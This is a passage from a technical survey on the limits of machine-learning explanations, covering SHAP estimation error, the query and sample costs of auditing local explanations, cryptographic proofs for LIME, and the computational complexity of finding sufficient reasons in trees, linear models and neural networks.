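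Paired sampling, a popular shortcut, evaluates each sampled set of features together with its complement, all the other features. Li and colleagues also prove that this reduces the average squared error if the product of the two sets' values is positive on average, as it is for a model whose outputs are always positive. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

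Each evaluation of $v$ takes one run of the model per background input, because $v(S)$ is an average over background data. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 background inputs in their experiments on tabular data. At that rate, 1.2 million evaluations would take 120 million runs.

Even an accurate estimate of the score may not answer the user's question. The rising and falling models constructed earlier both have a score of exactly 0.1, so more sampling only brings both estimates closer to 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about an average over simple models that were not built to mislead. Suppose $f(x)=ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and we explain the output at $x=1$ using a baseline over which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6. The slope at 1 is $2a-1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the exact score is $0.4a-1$, which is positive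 only when $a$ exceeds 2.5. The exact score therefore has the wrong sign for the 30% of these models with $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also work out how many direct queries to a model it takes to answer a precise question about it, called an end-task. Their example is the search for spurious features. The user wants to know whether the output stays the same as a feature increases by up to $\delta$ (here a distance, not a probability) or rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. The user must know a limit $L$ on how much the output can change per unit of the feature.

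The test queries the model at $n$ random points in the range and reports a response if any output is higher than at the original input. It never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction comes from the limit on the slope. If the output has risen by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it can't return to its old level within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. Any query in that interval of length $2\varepsilon/L$ therefore detects the rise, and each random query lands there with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this probability is 40%. The probability that five queries all miss the interval is $0.6^5$, or 8%, so the test has a sensitivity of 92%. The limit on the slope doesn't help SHAP, because the random-guessing theorem still holds for models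 with such a limit.

The formula is slightly too optimistic because it assumes the whole interval lies inside the range. Suppose the output stays flat until the feature has increased by 0.04, then rises by 0.01 over the last stretch. Only queries in the last 20% of the range reveal this rise, so five random queries find it with a probability of 67%. Evenly spaced queries work better. With three queries at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every point lies within 0.0084 of a query, so a rise of 0.01 always shows up.

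The number of queries becomes a problem when several features can change at once. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels where a watermark may appear on an image. The inputs that reveal a rise now form a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are 40% as long as those of the whole region. The cube fills $0.4^{10}$ of the region, or about one part in 10,000, and finding it with 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 queries. Each additional feature multiplies the number of queries by about 2.5.

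The table uses the same values of $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for every number of features. The random tests have a sensitivity of 90%. The grid tries every combination of three values per feature and never misses a rise.

| Features that change together | Random queries, rise well inside the region | Random queries, rise in a corner | Queries on a grid | Minimum for any test with 90% sensitivity and no false alarms |
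|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,200 | 243 | 29 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,049 | 922 |
| 20 | 210 million | $2\times10^{14}$ | 3.5 billion | 944,000 |

The last column follows from a second theorem in the same paper, which shows that the number of queries any test needs grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, the region has room for 1,024 separate cubes with sides of 0.02. A model could be flat everywhere except for a rise in one of them. Until a query lands in that cube, the model gives the same outputs and gradients as a completely flat one, so a user who wants to find the rise with 90% probability has to search about 90% of the cubes.

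Testing ten features one at a time would take only 30 queries on such a grid. That is enough to show what happens when a single feature changes, but it would miss any response that requires two features to change together. For the model $x_1x_2$ at (0,0), increasing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, while increasing both raises it. The exponential number of queries is a worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect that more efficient tests exist for models with more structure. They add that nobody has yet worked out which questions people can reliably answer with the faster tests now in use.

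### Checking whether equal explanations mean equal labels

Direct queries are no help to people who can't run the model whenever they like. They may have only a collection of past decisions, each with the explanation that the company gave for it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures of faithfulness that such people can estimate. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for input $x$, and draw another input $x'$ from the data. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same label:

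$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr).$$

Sufficiency also counts inputs that the explanation fits but that received a different one:

$$m^s(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr).$$

Suppose a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the other photographs given this explanation, whereas sufficiency concerns every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole system.

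High consistency doesn't always make an explanation informative. SHAP is perfectly consistent because completeness forces two inputs with identical scores to have the same output, but the user already knows that output. LIME can lack even this consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to a model whose label depends on whether two features have the same sign, and it returned the same coefficients at (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), although the labels differ.

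To estimate either measure for one explanation to within $\epsilon$ of its true value with 90% probability, an auditor needs $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ inputs, or about 600 for a margin of five percentage points. But consistency is measured only among inputs that share the explanation, and sufficiency only among inputs that the explanation fits. If one input in 10,000 qualifies, collecting 600 takes about six million draws.

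In an example from the *Adult* dataset, which researchers use to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, asking for a more precise rule left less data for checking it. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchor rules for the same person, one with a precision threshold of 0.5 and one with a threshold of 0.95. The looser rule fitted 7,438 people in the test data, and 95% of them got the same prediction. The stricter rule fitted 1,690, of whom 98% did. Only 53 people received the stricter rule as their own explanation, compared with 2,364 for the looser one.

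To score the whole system, the auditor can take each sampled input, find the share of other inputs with the same explanation that also have the same label, and average these shares. An explanation that occurs only once counts as 0. This makes the estimate too low whenever there are many different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that for consistency the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac4n+\Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)p(\pi)}\Bigr)^2,$$

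where $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs with explanation $\pi$.

The paper tests this estimate on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true consistency was 1. A tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9. This fits the theorem well, since the sum in brackets would be 0.12 for that many samples if all leaves were equally common. The paper also derives a simpler rule that sets the sample size from the number of explanations. For a typical error of 0.1 and 2,048 explanations, that rule gives about 14 million samples, far more than needed here.

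If every input has its own explanation, no amount of data is enough to check whether an explainer is consistent. The proof compares two explainers. One gives a different explanation to every input, so it is perfectly consistent. The other pairs up inputs with opposite labels and gives both inputs in each pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 1/2. When there are infinitely many inputs, a random sample almost certainly contains no complete pair, so the two explainers look identical on the sample.

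The same thing happened in an experiment with film reviews, where an explainer that highlighted every word of a review got an estimated consistency of 0, although its true consistency was 1. SHAP got an estimate of 0.02 on *Adult*, also with a true value of 1, because almost everyone had a unique list of scores. Rounding the scores down to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, but an auditor who does this is testing a coarser explanation than the one the company gave.

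### Auditing explanations that cover a region

Explanations rarely repeat when features are continuous, so *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* treats a local explanation at $x$ as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should agree with $f$ there. An anchor fits this definition exactly, with a box as its region and a classifier that gives the same label everywhere. Gradients and LIME fit it more loosely, with a linear classifier on some ball around the input. SHAP doesn't fit, because its scores come with neither a region nor a classifier.

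The local loss is the share of the region's data on which the explanation is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl(g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr).$$

The auditor chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and wants to know the share of inputs whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. The average local loss couldn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, though it would be simpler.

The auditor receives only $n$ random inputs with their labels and explanations. The estimated share may be off by up to $\epsilon_2$, and the threshold $\gamma$ may have a relative error of up to $\epsilon_1$. With $\gamma=\epsilon_1=0.1$, an explanation with a local loss between 0.09 and 0.11 may count as either good or bad.

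What matters most for the cost is the locality $\lambda$, the smallest probability mass of any region in the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac1{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}\right)$$

inputs, where $\tilde O$ leaves out logarithms as well as constants. Their auditor splits the inputs into two groups and uses the second group to test the explanations given for the first. Suppose that every region covers at least 1% of the data, so $\lambda=0.01$, and again let $\gamma=\epsilon_1=0.1$. Telling a local loss of 0.10 from one of 0.11 takes on the order of $1/0.01^2=10{,}000$ test inputs inside the region. Since only one input in 100 lands there, the auditor needs about a million in total.

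Combining rough evidence from many regions can fail to make up for having fewer test inputs in each. Suppose one company's explanations are perfect for half of its customers and wrong on half of the region for the rest, while each of another company's explanations is wrong on a quarter of its region. With $\gamma=0.3$, the share of bad explanations is 1/2 for the first company and 0 for the second. But if the auditor has only one test input per region, a quarter of these inputs contradict the explanation at both companies, however many regions there are. With two test inputs per region, the auditor can see a difference, because both inputs contradict the explanation in 12.5% of the first company's regions and in 6.25% of the second's.

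The general lower bound extends this idea to classifiers for which even several test inputs per region reveal nothing. For every auditor, there is a classifier and an explainer with locality $\lambda$ such that the auditor fails with probability at least 1/3 if

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},\qquad \epsilon=\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the required number of inputs therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, as in the upper bound. The result holds for almost any data distribution with a continuous feature, and the explanations can be as simple as anchors. It does require $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ below 1/48 and $\lambda$ below $\epsilon_2^2$, so it doesn't apply to the example with a million inputs.

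### How small the regions have to be

An explainer could keep audits cheap by using large regions, but then simple explanations may no longer be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, each holding a third of the inputs. The middle sphere has one label, and the inner and outer spheres have the other. The gaps between them are small and depend on $d$. Now take any linear explanation on a ball around a point of the outer sphere. The theorem shows that either its local loss is at least 1/6 or its region contains at most

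$$3^{1-d}$$

of the data. In a large ball the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. A ball small enough for a flat boundary to work contains hardly any data.

With $d=20$, an accurate explanation covers at most one in $3^{19}$ (about 1.2 billion) inputs. An auditor would need roughly that many inputs to expect one that the explanation covers and can be tested on. With $\gamma=\epsilon_1=0.1$, the upper bound on the number of inputs needed is 10,000 times larger.

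The figure of one billion combines results about different kinds of explainer. The lower bound applies to explainers that use constant classifiers on boxes, while the spheres example applies to those that use linear classifiers on balls. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that similar examples exist for anchors, but they don't construct one. The constants are also small, so with both tolerances at 0.01 and $\lambda=3^{-19}$, the proof as written guarantees failure only up to about 84,000 inputs. The dependence on $\lambda$ is therefore better established than any particular number.

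One sentence can completely describe the classifier in this example, because its label depends only on the distance from the centre. The example shows that linear explanations are a poor choice for this classifier, not that it is hard to explain.

The size of the regions in practice is less clear. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that a saliency map is so specific to its picture that the corresponding linear classifier would hardly work on any other natural image. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. They expect anchors to remain auditable on tabular data with few features. The *Adult* example supports this, since even the stricter rule applied to about a tenth of the test data.

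The locality $\lambda$ is also pessimistic, because a single tiny region makes it tiny even if all the others are large. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average label in a region around each input, which for an anchor amounts to estimating its precision. It uses a different measure, $\alpha$, which is the largest number of inputs none of which lies in another's region. The paper proves that inputs whose regions have a mass of at most $\lambda$ make up no more than $2\lambda\alpha$ of the data. If $\alpha$ is 10, for example, at most 2% of inputs have regions that cover 0.1% of the data or less, and an auditor who tolerates a small error can ignore those inputs.

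The bounds on the sample size depend on two refinements of $\alpha$. The first, $\alpha_1$, counts only sets of such separate inputs that the possible models can label in every combination. The second, $\alpha_2$, counts only inputs whose region contains both labels. For a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/\varepsilon$ labelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better in the worst case. This agrees with the earlier result on audits, because a high-dimensional space can contain a huge number of small, separate regions.

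### What more access would change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations can't guarantee that the explanations are true in high-dimensional settings. They call for a third-party auditor with more access, possibly to the model's parameters or training data, and leave open which kind of access would be enough.

If the auditor could query the model, they could choose test inputs inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. In the example with $\lambda=0.01$, around 10,000 queries would then be enough to test one explanation, even if the region covered only a billionth of the data.

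This assumes the auditor can generate realistic inputs inside the region. The local loss is a share of real data, so it depends on the data distribution as well as the model's outputs. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating the averages can be impossible even for a learner who knows the model completely but doesn't know the distribution. Suppose a bank's explanations cover 1,000 separate regions, each with some accepted and some refused applicants. An auditor with a full copy of the model can tell who would be accepted, but still needs data from each region to estimate what share of its applicants the model accepts. If the auditor spreads queries evenly over a region instead, the result describes a different population, much as the precision of an anchor for images describes composite pictures.

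A company may refuse to hand over its model and may have reasons to cheat, and experiments have shown that providers can manipulate explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to rule out some forms of cheating without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. With each decision, it then sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify that the company computed both the decision and the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about those weights.

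LIME relies on random samples, and a dishonest bank could pick samples that give a convenient result. The protocol therefore derives the samples from two random numbers, one chosen by the bank and one by the customer. Solving LIME's regression inside the proof would be slow, so the bank solves it outside and proves only that its solution is optimal. For neural networks and standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A customer can check the proof without collecting other people's decisions.

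The proof guarantees only that the calculation is correct, while an audit of local loss aims to establish more. A correct calculation doesn't help when the input lies so far from the decision boundary that all of LIME's samples get the same label, which leaves the explanation empty. Yadav and colleagues address this case with BorderLIME, a variant that searches in several random directions for a nearby input with the other label and explains the model around that input. The customer can verify the result without trusting the bank any more than before, but the explanation describes the model's behaviour around a different input from the customer's own.

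## How hard it is to compute explanations that are provably sufficient

An auditor who sees only a sample of decisions cannot be certain that an explanation has no exceptions. Someone who has the whole model may be able to prove that there are none, because the model's definition logically determines whether certain feature values force a particular output. Adnan Darwiche, Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and other computer scientists have developed this logic-based approach since about 2018. It requires no test data, but the computation can take a very long time.

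### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason for the output at an input $x$ is a set $S$ of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take:

$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z.$$

Here $(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all others from $z$. A sufficient reason is therefore an anchor with perfect precision, and it holds even for combinations of values that never occur in the data. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to get a different output while all other features stay fixed. If distance is the number of features changed, the smallest contrastive reason gives the nearest counterfactual.

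The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

The model $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\text{ OR } x_3$ at the input (1,1,1) shows the difference between a subset-minimal sufficient set and the smallest one. A greedy algorithm starts with all three features and tries to drop them one at a time. If it tries $x_3$ first, it drops it, because the other two still guarantee the output 1. It then has to keep $x_1$, because with only $x_2$ fixed, the output would be 0 if $x_1$ and $x_3$ were both 0. It keeps $x_2$ for the same reason. The result, $\{x_1,x_2\}$, is subset-minimal, although $\{x_3\}$ is also sufficient and smaller. The algorithm would have found $\{x_3\}$ if it had tried $x_1$ first.

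Greedy deletion needs only one check per feature, because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. If no single feature can be removed while keeping the reason sufficient, no larger set of features can be removed either. No similar shortcut exists for finding the smallest sufficient reason in general.

Changing the output to 0 in this example requires changing $x_3$ and at least one of the other two features, so the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$. The sufficient reasons $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ each share a feature with both of them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes the general rule that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive reason, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. An algorithm that lists all reasons of one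 kind can therefore work out the other kind.

### Which questions are hard for which models

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the problem. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and coNP those for which it can check a proposed counterexample.
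- #P contains the problems of counting such solutions.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that problems that are hard for any of these classes except P have no polynomial-time algorithm.

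In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used these classes to examine the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. Their results apply to yes-or-no features and networks built from ReLU units.

| Question about one input | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
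| Can changing at most $k$ features alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The problem in every row is hard for neural networks because a network can represent any logical formula. Deciding whether a small sufficient reason exists is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy because it requires searching for a small set of features and, for each candidate set, searching for values of the remaining features that change the output.

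The belief holds for most of the table, but a model that looks simple is not always easy to explain. People often explain a decision tree's output by the path the input follows. This path is a sufficient reason, but it can be longer than necessary. Suppose a tree for the example above tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, and tests $x_3$ only if one of them is 0. The input (1,1,1) reaches its leaf after the first two tests, so the path leaves out $x_3$, which is sufficient by itself. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy, since the algorithm only has to look at the leaves that remain reachable, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete.

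For a linear classifier, we can find a smallest sufficient reason by sorting the features by how much they contribute. Take a model that accepts when $3x_1+2x_2+x_3\ge 3$, again at (1,1,1). The best single feature to fix is $x_1$, which contributes most. Even if both other features drop to 0, the total is still 3, so $\{x_1\}$ is a sufficient reason. Counting the accepted inputs is much harder because it amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack. But Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate this count efficiently for linear classifiers, and can compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks.

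Their hardness results apply even to networks with only a few layers, so they don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. A finer analysis, which treats the number $k$ of changed features as small, shows that the question in the first row is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a further assumption from complexity theory holds.

Combining simple models can also make explanations harder to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that polynomial-time algorithms exist for several kinds of explanation if an ensemble contains only a few decision trees, but not if it contains a few linear models. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees can have up to $10^{200}$. Linear models have no such list of cases to check, and two of them together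 can test whether a weighted sum equals a given total. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete.

### Reasons that allow a few exceptions

Strict sufficient reasons often contain too many features to be useful. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the hypothetical example of a loan approval that follows with certainty only from six conditions, while two of them, on income and debt, leave exceptions for just 2% of the applicants who meet them. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study this relaxed version. They require

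$$\Pr\bigl(f(y)=f(x)\mid y_S=x_S\bigr)\ge\delta,$$

where each feature of $y$ outside $S$ is an independent fair coin flip.

Allowing exceptions makes the explanation shorter but harder to find. For any $\delta$ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a set of at most $k$ features meets the condition is complete for the class NP^PP, which contains the whole second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm has to search through the sets and, for each one, compute the share of a huge number of inputs that keep the label.

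Sampling resolves the second difficulty if the user accepts a small gap between the probabilities to be distinguished. By a bound in the paper, 879 random inputs are enough to distinguish a probability of at least 95% from one below 90%, with at most a one-in-three chance of error, and repeating the test makes errors rare. Searching through the sets remains hard even with this gap. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, for any $\alpha>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most $d^{1-\alpha}$ times as large as necessary, while returning all $d$ features already guarantees a factor of $d$.

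The proof turns a logical formula into a model for which a small explanation exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. The model replaces each variable of the formula with the AND of many copies, and the input to explain has every copy set to 1. Fixing all copies of a variable makes it true, while leaving them free almost certainly sets at least one to 0, which makes the variable false. Choosing which features to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment. The model also returns 1 if every feature in a large extra block equals 1. If no assignment works, the only way to secure the output is to fix almost the whole block, which can be made as large as necessary.

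Koriche and colleagues list later results by other researchers that prove the same limit on approximation for decision trees. However, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the search is in NP for trees, because adding up leaves gives the probability for any candidate set.

Greedy deletion no longer works either. For example, a model with three features might return 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. At (1,1,1) it returns 1. If the user asks for a probability of at least 60%, the algorithm starts with all three features fixed, where the probability is 100%. Freeing any one of them lowers it to 50%, so the algorithm stops with all three. But the empty set would have been enough, because five of the eight possible inputs, or 62.5%, give the output 1. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) traces the difficulty to this lack of monotonicity,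 meaning that fixing more features can lower the probability. It cites a 2022 proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a subset-minimal set is NP-hard for decision trees once exceptions are allowed.

### When exact SHAP scores are cheap

The structure of some models lets an algorithm compute exact SHAP scores without summing the exponentially many terms in the formula. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if features are independent, SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for exactly those models whose average output can be computed in polynomial time.

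One direction follows from completeness, since subtracting all the scores from the output leaves the average. For the other direction, suppose the input to explain has every feature equal to 1, and let $V_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of $k$ features. Now keep each feature at 1 with probability $z/(1+z)$ and draw it as usual otherwise. The average output $E_z$ under this new distribution satisfies

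$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} z^k V_k=(1+z)^d\,E_z.$$

Computing $E_z$ for $d+1$ values of $z$ gives enough linear equations to find every $V_k$. For AND with two fair coins, both sides equal $\tfrac14+z+z^2$, so $V_0=\tfrac14$ and $V_1=V_2=1$. Finding the $V_k$ once with a feature switched on and once with it switched off gives that feature's SHAP score.

The average output of a decision tree is easy to compute by summing over its leaves, and that of a linear regression by plugging in the average of each feature. Logistic regression passes a linear function through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, which makes its average output, and therefore its SHAP scores, #P-hard to compute. A developer can avoid the problem by explaining the linear function's output before it goes through the curve, but the scores then add up to log-odds instead of a probability.

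Real features are rarely independent, and when they are dependent, the difficulty of computing SHAP scores depends on the version of SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that conditional SHAP is NP-hard under a naive Bayes distribution, in which all the other features depend on a single one, even if the model returns the value of one feature. It is also #P-hard when the distribution is given by the rows of a dataset. They conclude that no change to TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, can make it compute exact conditional scores in polynomial time unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong.

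*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the interventional version, which TreeSHAP usually computes, is much easier. The results also cover hidden Markov models, distributions in which each feature depends on an unobserved state that changes from one feature to the next.

| Model | Version of SHAP | Independent features | Rows of a dataset | Hidden Markov model |
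|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, ensembles that add up the outputs of trees | Interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The same models | Conditional | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |
| Ensembles whose trees vote on a class | Either | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The difference between the two kinds of ensemble comes from linearity. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, an algorithm can compute the scores for each tree separately and add those up too. This doesn't work for a majority vote, which isn't a sum. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even in its simplest version, which uses a single fixed baseline input. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies network width as a central bottleneck, at least for binarized networks, whose weights take only two values.

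### Irrelevant features with large scores

Researchers can also judge SHAP scores against sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In one of their examples, a model with four yes-or-no features returns 1 only at (0,0,0,1), (0,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,0). At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and the only subset-minimal sufficient reason consists of the last three features. The first feature is irrelevant because its value makes no difference once the others are 0. With uniformly distributed inputs, however, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0.17 and each of the others −0.12, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

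The score reflects a real property of the model. All three inputs with output 1 have a first feature of 0, so fixing that feature at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. But this does little to explain why the model outputs 0 at (0,0,0,0).

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives an even smaller example, in which the model returns the second feature if the first is 1 and the third if the first is 0. At (1,0,1) the model does not use the third feature, yet that feature's Shapley value is 1/8. At (1,1,1) the first feature's Shapley value is 0, although it belongs to the sufficient reason $\{x_1,x_2\}$.

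Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of the functions, there is at least one input where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happens at 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature has the largest score at only 0.16% of inputs. No training procedure would produce most of these functions, so the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this problem exist for any number of features.

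Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The examples support the narrower conclusion that nobody should use the size of a SHAP score to judge whether a feature is relevant in the logical sense. Relevance is also a limited measure of importance, because it has no degrees. A feature that matters only for one rare combination of values counts as just as relevant as one that almost always decides the output.

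A corrected score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would be hard to compute. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* considers a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. For this class, exact SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time under a uniform distribution, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for the corrected score would therefore imply P = NP. This argument doesn't hold if the class is restricted to decision trees, because *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) reports that relevance can be decided in polynomial time for them.

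### Explaining the whole model instead of one output

Bassan and colleagues find that some of these problems become easier if the explanation covers the whole model. Their global version averages the probability of an unchanged output over all inputs $x$:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E_x\,\Pr_z\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr).$$

It is the chance that two random inputs get the same output, given that they agree on the features in $S$. For the AND of two fair coin flips, this chance is 5/8 when $S$ is empty, 3/4 when it contains one feature and 1 when it contains both.

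The global version is monotone, so adding a feature to $S$ never lowers $v(S)$. If the model accepts a share $p$ of a group of inputs that agree on $S$, two random members of the group get the same output with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Splitting the group by another feature gives subgroups whose shares average to $p$, weighted by size, and because this function is convex, its average over the subgroups is at least its value for the whole group. At a single input, however, adding a feature can lower the probability. For AND at (1,0), it falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when the first feature is added to the empty set.

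Monotonicity makes greedy deletion work again. Bassan and colleagues prove that greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. The same holds for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset. The corresponding problems for a single input are NP-hard.

The definition behind the result for datasets allows explanations that describe the dataset more than the model. For example, if every row has a different income, then fixing income picks out a single row, and $v(\{\text{income}\})$ equals 1 even if the model ignores income.

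The difficulty of finding the smallest global reason also depends on how much each feature adds as the set grows. A function is supermodular if each feature adds at least as much to a larger set, as in the AND example, where the first feature adds 1/8 and the second adds 1/4. It is submodular if each feature adds at most as much. If features are independent, the global objective is supermodular for sufficient reasons and submodular for contrastive ones. An algorithm that repeatedly adds the most useful feature is then guaranteed to find a contrastive reason at most $O(\ln|D|)$ times as large as the smallest one, where $|D|$ is the number of rows in the dataset. For sufficient reasons, the bound also depends on how strongly the features interact. For a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded factor unless P = NP, even with one row of data.

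The logarithmic bound helps little if its assumptions are taken literally. A dataset whose features are exactly independent must contain every combination of their values, which for 20 yes-or-no features means more than a million rows. The logarithm of a million is about 14, while returning all 20 features is never worse than a factor of 20. A global reason also can't replace a local one for a rejected applicant, who wants to know about a single decision.

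### Hard problems that solvers often solve

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct for every model in the class. If a company claims its software can find the smallest sufficient reason for any neural network within seconds, then, assuming P ≠ NP, the software must sometimes be slow, return a larger set or return one that isn't sufficient. The theorem doesn't show which of these happens for a particular trained network, or how often. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that people regularly solve optimization problems that are NP-hard in general.

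Users can also accept a weaker guarantee, under which an explanation only has to be sufficient when the free features stay within a small distance of their input values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses greedy deletion to find subset-minimal reasons of this kind for neural networks. Each deletion requires a proof from a network verifier. This verification problem is also NP-complete and remains difficult for large networks, but verifiers complete many of the proofs in practice.

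Hardness may also come from unusual inputs. Koriche and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Blanc, Lange and Tan for inputs drawn uniformly at random. If a shallow decision tree agrees with the model on almost all inputs, then for most inputs, the features on the input's path through the tree suffice with high probability. The guarantee can fail for some inputs, and a user may not know whether theirs is one of them.

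Koriche and colleagues themselves replace the hard objective with an easier one. Their explanation is a linear function with at most $k$ nonzero weights that matches the model exactly at the input. Ideally, the model's output would vary as little as possible among inputs to which the linear function gives the same value. Minimising this variation, which they call the relevance error, is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. They therefore minimise the ordinary error of the linear fit on random samples and prove that the relevance error is at most

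$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$$

times the fitting error. The number $\sigma$ sets how closely the samples cluster around the input. With five weights and $\sigma=3$, the factor is 1.3, but each feature then differs from the original in only about 5% of samples. With $\sigma=0$, the samples cover all inputs evenly and the factor rises to 32. In their experiments, an exact solver found the best fit to the samples within seconds on small and medium-sized problems, but on the largest ones it could no longer prove that its answer was optimal.

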